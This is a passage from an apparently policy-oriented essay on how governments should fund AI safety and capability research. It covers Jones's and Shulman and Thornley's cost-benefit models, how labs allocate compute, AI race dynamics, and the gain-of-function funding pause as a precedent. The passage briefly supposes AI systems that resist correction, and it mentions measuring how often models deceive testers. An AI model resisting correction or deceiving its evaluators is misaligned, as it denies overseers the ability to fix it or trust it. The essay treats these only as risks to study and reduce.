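In the first row, people expect to lose $0.5 billion in the first year, but accepting that loss is worthwhile because they find out whether to continue. If they can't reverse the decision, full use is a bad bet, a partial trial is better, and a reliable laboratory test is better still. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption gives an optimistic government a reason to slow down, while a pessimistic one might start with limited use to learn more.

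Gans writes mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument suits public programmes that officials can correct. A hospital, for example, can withdraw a sepsis program that misses too many patients. The argument makes much less sense for loss of control, because people can't simply correct a system after discovering that it resists correction. They can learn something from laboratory tests and from failures of weaker systems, as they did in July 2026. That gives a government a reason to pay for better tests before it pays for stronger models.

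Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. The developer in its model may care too little about harm to others and may know more than the government. The best protection against the worst case is a limit on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the government revises as evidence arrives. A developer who goes slower than the limit does no harm in the model, because holding back keeps open the option of stopping. But some side effects appear only after long use, and by then a limit that looked cautious may already have let the technology spread too far.

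## How much to spend on making AI safer

Delaying superintelligence makes it safer mainly if researchers use the time well, and their research needs funding. In a 2025 paper, Charles Jones examines how much of their income people should give up to fund this research.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones notes that during the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it could be worthwhile.

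Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease with a death rate of 0.44%. He also notes that the pandemic was fairly short, while spending on AI safety might have to continue for a decade or more. A bigger difference is that people had good reason to think staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody has comparable evidence about how a year of safety research affects the chance of extinction.

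### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, the best choice in Jones's model satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01. The *risk* is 1%, which he considers a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades. The *value of life* is 180 years of consumption, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year ($56,000). The lower bound is therefore

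0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

At that level, each person pays about $1,000. Paying 1% more costs another $10 and lowers a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, or one in a million. At the usual value of a statistical life, that reduction is also worth $10, so people have no reason to pay more or less.

For his main estimates, Jones assumes that the danger arrives once, in ten years, and that research could remove at most half of the risk. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and that each further dollar would achieve less than the last. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

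| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Research can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5 |

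Jones also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or research did little to reduce it. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and lowered the share of runs where the best amount was zero to 12.8%.

However, the 15.8% figure fails a simple check. Spending that much would cost the average American about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over the decade. It would lower their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, less than half the cost. The March 2025 version of the model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost.

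Charging people for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 1% risk then justifies no spending, which is Jones's answer for a risk of 0.1%. A 5% risk, the median in the largest survey of AI researchers, justifies 8.3% of GDP a year, and it takes a 10% risk to justify 15.8%. The rough lower bound also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so even 0.18% would be about $56 billion a year.

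The case for very large budgets therefore depends more on the size of the risk than the paper suggests. Jones's conclusion can still hold if the researchers' median estimate is right, but if the risk is 1%, it needs better evidence that safety research works.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* without asking for a large share of GDP. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue for heavy spending on behalf of future generations. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject any government that tried.

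They argue that governments should instead apply the cost-benefit tests they already use for road safety and pollution. They propose a package of measures against risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

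1. Five billion deaths would be at least 5/9 of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

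The package passes the test, and about 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. The inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

However, about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs goes to preventing pandemics, including a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. The result for the whole package therefore can't show that the AI spending is worthwhile. But by the same cautious method, the AI spending would be worthwhile on its own if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

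Shulman and Thornley also expect returns to fall quickly as spending rises. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it ends civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, as would an early warning system that halves the second. But if a government already has one, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point. Beyond the projects that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, longtermists could try to persuade voters to pay voluntarily for the future. At $5 per American, this would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley would spend on refuges where survivors could rebuild.

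### How far the value of a statistical life stretches

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. A worker might accept $1,000 less in pay for a job that is safer by that amount. At the same rate, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk of death and $10 million to avoid certain death, but hardly anyone has $10 million. The amount people can pay must therefore level off as the risk grows. Jones's model allows for some of this, because giving up more money hurts more when people have less left to spend.

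The standard value of a statistical life tends to exaggerate what people can pay to escape a large danger and to understate what they would want in return for accepting one. The second error arises when a government imposes a large risk. Someone who would accept $1,000 to take on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, for example, might refuse any sum to take on a 50% risk. The figure is more reliable for judging a single programme, which changes each person's risk only slightly.

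Other ways of valuing life give lower estimates of the benefit. American medical researchers often value a year of healthy life at $50,000, a figure from the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000, which roughly corrects for inflation and growth, their cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 it would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth. However, all these figures leave out deaths in other countries, and counting them would raise the estimates.

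### What the first billion buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction by imagining thousands of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains what the estimate means but isn't evidence for it. In Jones's model, spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from zero to 99% of the removable risk, a range that covers nearly every possibility.

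The two papers differ most on small budgets. With Jones's main assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 1 in 900,000, far short of the 1 in 65,000 that Shulman and Thornley's test requires. Jones gets this small effect because his formula assumes that no especially good projects lack funding, so the first billion buys hardly more safety than the hundredth. If good researchers are turning down promising work for lack of funds or chips, the first billion could be many times more effective.

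That seems likely while budgets are small, but it is a poor argument for spending $310 billion a year. One car buyer can pay $1,000 for better brakes without changing the price of brakes. A country that suddenly spent 1% of its GDP on safety research would mostly bid up the pay of the few people who can supervise it. Jones's model includes diminishing returns but no limit on how fast the field can grow. A government could avoid much of this waste by raising its budget in stages and checking whether the extra work makes models measurably safer.

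Partial measurements are possible. Companies can record how often a model deceives its testers before and after a new kind of training, and what the training cost. A drop in deception during tests can't be converted directly into a lower chance of extinction, but a method that doesn't reduce deception even in tests is unlikely to deserve a larger grant.

### What governments and companies spend now

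Public spending is tiny by comparison. Shulman and Thornley put total spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They rely partly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, so the total is probably higher now. They cite only one American programme, the National Science Foundation's $20 million for safe learning systems.

Companies may spend much more than Shulman and Thornley's figure for the whole world. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026,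 a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If research and development took half of that, safety's 6% share would be about $1.2 billion a year, at least 12 times Shulman and Thornley's figure.

The 6% figure covers a single week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of chips doesn't measure the total effort. A team of 50 people reading a model's answers may use almost no computing. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators check figures like these.

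### A fixed share or a tax on chips

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied that proportion to its research computing, the safety share would rise more than fivefold. A third of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would be about $1.7 billion.

Reserving a fixed share of AI funding for safety is easy to explain, and it makes safety funding grow along with capability funding. But the share doesn't depend on what the research achieves, and it gives people a reason to relabel existing projects as safety work. It also matters which total the share is taken from. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be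 less than 1% of its total in three years.

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax could make companies pay for some of the danger they impose on others, and it would raise money from the industry rather than from other research budgets. A 5% tax on a $40 billion computing bill would bring in $2 billion a year if the company didn't cut its spending. That would pay for a large safety programme, but spending 1% of GDP on safety would take nearly eight times the entire bill.

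A simple tax on computing would also fall on hospitals and safety researchers. A government could refund them, but it would then have to decide which computing counts as safety work.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips

More money can't immediately produce more chips, so in the short run a laboratory has to take computing for safety from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from making models more capable.

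In Gan's example, a laboratory working at full speed gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. It goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control in that time. That probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, which he takes to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%.

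Moving chips from customers to safety research gives customers a worse service but doesn't slow development. Moving them from capability research delays every later model, and halving that research's share of chips delays the end by about four months. Safety researchers then have more time before each stage, but the laboratory also spends longer with models that are already dangerous, and customers wait longer for better ones.

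Gan caps customers' total loss at 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

| How the laboratory divides its computing | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75% |
| Customers give up enough for a constant 15% for safety | 58% |
| Customers give up the same value of service, mostly early on | 51% |
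| As above, but capability research may also give up chips | 50–51% |

Spending on safety early is better because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later danger. The laboratory starts by devoting more than a third of its computing to safety, then returns to 5% halfway to the final level of capability. Customers also lose less when the cuts come early, because the models they go without are weaker. The same approach lowers a 25% risk to 14%.

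Extra chips for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research, and the better source depends on what happens to capability computing once development ends. If it can all go to customers, they lose a lot when development finishes late, so they do better to give up some service now. If it would stand idle, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up chips too. The answer also depends on how the laboratory divides its chips. In Gan's baseline, capability research is the better source whenever it uses more than about 64% of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share could be below 64%, but Gan concludes that extra safety computing should probably come from slowing capability research.

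The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed anything like it. The model has one laboratory and assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the danger instead continues at full strength, devoting a constant share to safety leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. Even in the original example, more safety computing does not eliminate the risk. When customers sacrifice six times as much, the best plan still leaves a risk of 21%, provided the freed chips can serve them.

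The model is most useful to a government as a reason to fund safety work early. It also suggests that buying chips for safety researchers could help without taking anything from customers, provided the researchers use them for safety.

### Safety research that also makes models more capable

A safety method that also makes models more useful can speed up capability research, so whether it helps overall depends on how much sooner it makes superintelligence arrive. Suppose other safety work reduces the danger by 25% each year until then. A project that lowers the danger by 1% is worthwhile only if it brings superintelligence forward by less than about two weeks, while one that lowers it by 10% could bring superintelligence forward by four months and still do some good.

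Gan finds that uncertainty about whether safety research also advances capability matters more than uncertainty about how productive that research is. He considers a regulator who has to fix the shares of computing before knowing either. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, the regulator's choice comes within 0.15 percentage points of risk of an informed one at the main budget. When it does, the choice can be up to 5.9 points worse. The regulator could then have given more computing to safety research, because faster progress makes up for some of the service that customers lose.

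Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting all computing that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. In their made-up example of a company's accounts, capability research takes 64% of computing and other research 4%. About every two weeks, companies would publish such figures, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the other research, and an outside auditor would check them.

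That rule makes it hard to pass off capability work as safety work, which is what a regulator trying to slow development needs. A grant agency that followed it would reject some of the most valuable safety research, because making a model reliably do what people intend nearly always makes it more useful. The agency could instead ask applicants how much their method would add to a frontier model's abilities, and give priority to work that adds little, such as tests for deception or tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

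Publication counts are a weaker guide. *how much of ai labs research is safety* uses a language model to sort the companies' research into safety and other topics by title, but a title doesn't show whether the method in a paper will also be used in next year's more capable model.

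## What one more public programme changes when firms and rivals build anyway

Jones and Bostrom ask what risks the whole world should take, and Gan studies how a leading laboratory should divide its chips. A minister with $500 million for machine learning faces a smaller decision. Companies and other countries will keep building frontier models whatever the minister does, so the minister should judge the programme only by the difference it makes.

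### How public money reaches frontier models

Published ideas usually take the longest to have an effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports that about 26% of patents cited a scientific article directly in 2018. About 61% of patents from 1975 to 2015 drew on one indirectly, for example by citing another patent that did. Basic discoveries take roughly 20 years to affect technology in rich countries. Ideas in machine learning can move much faster. Google, for example, bought Geoffrey Hinton's company within months of his team's success in 2012. But Clancy notes that major laboratories outside universities now drive AI progress, so an average academic grant probably matters less to AI than to biology.

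Grants also fund doctoral students, who can learn to train large networks and take that skill to any AI company a few years later. In the meantime, a grant may slow frontier development very slightly if it funds someone who would otherwise have worked for a company.

Public computing can also either hinder or help frontier companies. While chips are scarce, a government that buys them for hospitals or climate scientists leaves fewer for everyone else. Over several years, though, its orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and frontier companies can buy from those factories too.

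Governments are also customers. When an agency pays for access to a frontier model, the developer can spend the revenue on computing for the next one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this cycle of revenue and computing a flywheel.

Nobody has measured how much each kind of spending speeds up capability research. A reasonable guess at the order, from most to least, is:

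1. *Computing for general models.* Frontier companies can use subsidised chips, data centres and power almost at once.
2. *Research on general training methods.* Any developer can adopt a published method, including a careless one.
3. *Contracts for frontier models.* The revenue helps developers, but most of their revenue comes from other customers.
4. *Training researchers.* The effect takes years, and some graduates will work on medicine or safety.
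5. *Data and tools for other sciences.* Protein measurements mostly help biologists, although developers may also train general models on them.
6. *Narrow applied programmes.* A flood forecast gives a frontier developer almost nothing.

Safety research has no fixed place in this order, because some safety methods also make models more capable.

In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", meaning harmful technology from useful technology, for more than perhaps five years. This is a fair warning about general training methods, which developers can reuse anywhere, but it is less convincing for a finished mammogram program. Clancy adds that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

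### Public budgets and private ones

The Genesis Mission's $5 billion would cover Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for six or seven weeks at the company's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. The $1.2 billion that federal agencies expected to spend on unclassified AI research in 2016 would cover 11 days. Private budgets are also growing faster. By Todd's figures, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year during 2026.

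These comparisons suggest that most public programmes hardly advance the frontier, but spending is only a rough guide to their effect. Companies spend much of their money serving customers or repeating what rivals have already done. A low-cost programme that develops a new idea can matter more, as Canada's programme on neural networks did.

For a rough estimate, suppose a $5 billion programme puts $500 million into work that frontier developers can use, and those developers spend $100 billion a year on research. The programme adds 0.5% to one year's effort. If progress speeds up in proportion, the frontier moves forward by about 1.8 days. Gan assumes that a laboratory needs four times the research computing to work twice as fast, which would reduce the advance to about 0.9 days.

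Research at the frontier may also speed up as AI models do more of it. In Gan's scenario, research with AI that outperforms the top human experts is ten times as fast as research with AI that can only automate coding, given the same computing power. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines the company's progress.

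If companies' own models do more of the research, an academic grant contributes a smaller share of the progress. A project that takes 20 years to affect technology may also come too late to influence when superintelligence arrives. But companies may start using a useful published method sooner than before.

### When one day is enough to change the answer

Whether an effect of about a day is negligible depends on how much added extinction risk would outweigh the programme's benefits. Suppose a $5 billion programme returns $25 billion, a net benefit of $20 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Dividing $20 billion by that figure gives about 6 in a million, so the programme does more harm than good if it raises the chance of extinction by more than that.

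Suppose also that a month's delay in superintelligence would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This would be true, for example, if the risk were 5% and safety work were lowering it at a rate of 24% a year. Advancing the frontier by one day would then add about 33 in a million to the risk, more than five times the increase that would cancel the programme's $20 billion benefit. An advance of a little over four hours would be enough to cancel it.

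| What the programme does | Change in extinction risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the frontier where it is | None | +$20 billion |
| Advances the frontier by one day | +33 in a million | −$93 billion |
| Advances it by one day, but a month's delay cuts the risk by only 0.01 points | +3 in a million | +$9 billion |
| Lowers the risk through better safety methods | −10 in a million | +$54 billion |

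The programme and its effects are invented, and nobody could detect a change of 33 in a million. The value of a statistical life is only a rough guide to losses on this scale. But the example shows that a funder most needs to know whether the programme affects frontier AI development and how much extra time would reduce the risk. If extra time would not reduce the risk, bringing superintelligence forward by a day does not increase it.

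The table leaves out the benefits of getting superintelligence a day earlier. If superintelligence had a 95% chance of going well and then ended nearly all deaths at once, a day's advance would save, on average, about 160,000 of the 170,000 people who die each day. In a world of eight billion, an added risk of 33 in a million would kill about 270,000 people on average. Hurrying is still worse, but would be better if a month's delay cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. New medicine would probably take longer to end deaths, which strengthens the case for delay. Any concern for future generations strengthens it too.

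### The same question about engineered viruses

Clancy's report is the closest precedent for this kind of calculation. In it, Clancy asks whether faster science is worthwhile if science also helps terrorists engineer deadly viruses. The report's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

To estimate the harm, Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where all science stops for a year. A year of science permanently raises income by about 0.25%, and science accounts for roughly 56% of the steady rise in life expectancy. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technology, and the technology takes another 54 to spread around the world, so the average person waits about 74 years for these benefits. But a year of science also brings forward a "time of perils", when many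 more people can make dangerous viruses. A virus can cross the world in weeks, so the harm may arrive decades before the benefits.

In a simple version, a parent thinks about a child born when the perils begin and a later grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of the perils. One more year of danger costs the child and the grandchild a share d of their lifetime wellbeing each. The grandchild gains 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from better health. Science is worth continuing if

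2d < 0.125% + 0.261%,

which means d must be below about 0.2%. The full models put the limit at 0.13% to 0.15%. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so engineered viruses would have to do more damage than that every year to outweigh the benefits of science.

Clancy then derived estimates of the danger from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
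|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |

Both groups' estimates of ordinary deaths are far below the limit, so science passes easily if extinction is excluded. If extinction is included, the answer depends on how much the long-term future is worth, which the last row measures in years of wellbeing for everyone alive today. The ranges come from different assumptions about health. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, someone who discounts the future at 1.4% a year values it at about 95 such years. At any lower rate, the experts' forecasts can favour a pause. The superforecasters' forecasts favour one only at rates below about 0.05%.

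Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth. One reason is that forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Another is that the third of participants most worried about AI also gave estimates for asteroids, eruptions and other natural disasters that were 14 times higher than those of the least worried third, which suggests they are pessimistic in general.

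Even if the experts are right, scientists may already have published what a terrorist needs, in which case stopping science wouldn't delay the danger. Faster science might also produce defences sooner. Clancy gives each possibility a 50% chance. The chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction is then 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%. That figure doesn't settle the question by itself, because the loss in those cases could be enormous. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both.

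This conclusion is harder to apply to machine learning. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have, so there is less reason to prefer their forecasts here. Machine learning is also the field that creates the danger, whereas most science has nothing to do with engineered viruses. But if companies already have the ideas and staff they need, one more academic grant may not bring superintelligence any closer.

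Clancy also tests whether better science could offset the danger it brings sooner. A reform that speeds up science by a year would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to reduce the total risk, but a year of science normally reduces ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26%. The unplanned safety benefits of a capability programme are therefore unlikely to offset the danger it adds.

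### "Others will build it anyway"

Supporters of public funding often argue that if the United States holds back, China will build superintelligence first. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Trump administration can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological leadership as a national security issue. The worry about China is reasonable, because a rival with superintelligence might gain an overwhelming military advantage and might have built it less carefully. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

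However, a programme that advances the frontier by one day adds less than 1% to a lead of that length. If companies would make the same progress without public money, they would also keep the same lead. A supporter therefore can't dismiss the programme's danger on the grounds that companies will build superintelligence anyway, and also call the programme vital to staying ahead.

Small effects on security can matter, just as small effects on risk can. Suppose that moving from level with a rival to six months ahead raises the chance of finishing first from 50% to 90%. Each day of lead then adds about 0.22 percentage points to that chance. If the rival's system would be five points more likely to cause extinction, a day's lead lowers the risk by about 111 in a million, which is more than the 33 in a million that hurrying adds. On these numbers, public money for capability research is justified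 if the rival's system would be at least 1.5 points more likely to cause extinction.

That result holds only if the rival doesn't respond. If the rival also gains a day, the lead stays the same and everyone faces the danger sooner. This could easily happen with openly published research, because the rival can read it too.

It is also hard to know which developer is safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who justify going faster because they believe they are better at safety than their rivals, but two rivals can't both be right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever neglects safety may finish first, and that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

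A larger lead could also make the rival less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in a short simulated race affected how safely they played. This is weak evidence about governments, because the risk fell on the players themselves and the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis.

### How competitors respond

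Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

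If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, and that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 1,000, whoever causes it. The winner's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. But a firm that stays out while others build can expect −200. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect −184, so it joins. This example ignores the extra risk from the firm's own entry. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

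A subsidy that gives every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. It makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe when there are few firms, and more likely when there are many. Nobody knows which case describes the present industry, so a general subsidy for chips could either raise or lower the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, partly because private firms may become more careful in response. This benefit depends on the project staying cautious. If a government announced a careful project and then rushed it to beat China, it would only add another competitor.

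*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release systems too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long to learn from their rivals' experience. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Rivalry is only part of the problem, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes it from firms' impatience and from the danger they impose on others.

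At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two competing firms would stop. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each wants to stop as long as the other does, so the difficulty is coordination. A forum post titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the common view that each side does best by racing whatever its rival does.

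Rival firms need information and trust to stop together. When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. When they find out slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

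Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. In the simplest case, the result depends on four numbers:

- a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
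- b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.
- g is the speed of safety progress, as a share of full-speed capability progress.
- h is the yearly risk of disaster once capability is ahead of safety.

Racing is the only stable outcome if h < (1 − g)(a − b), and pacing is the only one if h > (1 − g)a. Between these limits, either is stable. The first limit reflects the growth both firms give up by pacing together. The second is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival.

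Suppose a is 20% a year, b is 15% and h is 2%.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Stable result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Racing |
| 80% | Racing or pacing |
| 95% | Pacing |

Public safety research could therefore make firms more willing to slow down, as well as making their models safer. But the speeds in the table are high, and if the danger grows gradually as capability gets further ahead, even very fast safety research may not rule out a race.

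Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its best models for a year and g is 50%, it can gain a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could report on models before release, which would make cheating less attractive. Funding such evaluators would cost a government far less than building frontier models.

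Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models describe profit-seeking firms, but the results may also apply to the United States and China. Governments may be harder to reassure than firms, because a military programme is easier to hide than a commercial product and each side may refuse to admit the other's inspectors.

### Which spending the argument supports

The claim that others will build superintelligence anyway is a good argument for capability funding only in fairly unusual conditions. The money has to change who finishes first, the recipient has to be clearly safer than the rival, and the rival must be unable to copy the work or match the spending. A small open grant doesn't meet these conditions because anyone can use the results. A large secret programme might meet them, but it is also the most likely to make a rival speed up.

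The argument is much stronger for safety research. If several developers will continue whatever a government does, a safety method they can all use lowers the danger no matter who finishes first, so publishing it is an advantage. Some of the benefit would disappear if companies responded by cutting their own safety budgets, so public money is most useful for work they wouldn't pay for, such as independent testing.

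Even if firms and rivals will build advanced AI anyway, a government that pays for a general model much like those companies already sell may gain little capability and no safety. The project could still be worthwhile if it gave scientists access they couldn't otherwise afford, but that benefit has nothing to do with winning a race. Flood forecasts and cancer screening also have benefits that a government can judge without predicting what China will build.

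## Conditions that can be attached to public money

The closest precedent for attaching conditions to machine learning grants is probably the White House's 2014 pause in federal funding for some gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams doing this kind of research altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams. Supporters said such experiments could show which wild viruses to watch, while critics feared that an altered virus might escape. The White House paused the funding after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples.

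### What the virus funding pause stopped and missed

The pause began in October 2014 and covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The NIH told about 20 projects to stop and later allowed about half of them to resume. Scientists with private or foreign money could carry on, because the White House only asked them to stop.

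The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, the Department of Health and Human Services had to review the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them, but it received only a few in the next five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had not explained what it meant by "reasonably anticipated", the phrase used to determine which proposals needed review.

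One project shows how much depended on such judgments. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover this work, but required the researchers to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Although this limit was clear, the NIH relied on EcoHealth to say when an experiment had crossed it. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH also said these viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

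In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money, the largest gap in the earlier policies.

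That gap would be much wider in AI. American virologists depend heavily on the NIH, so a funding pause stops much of their work, but a frontier AI company could continue with its own money.

### Narrow grants, tests and staged payments

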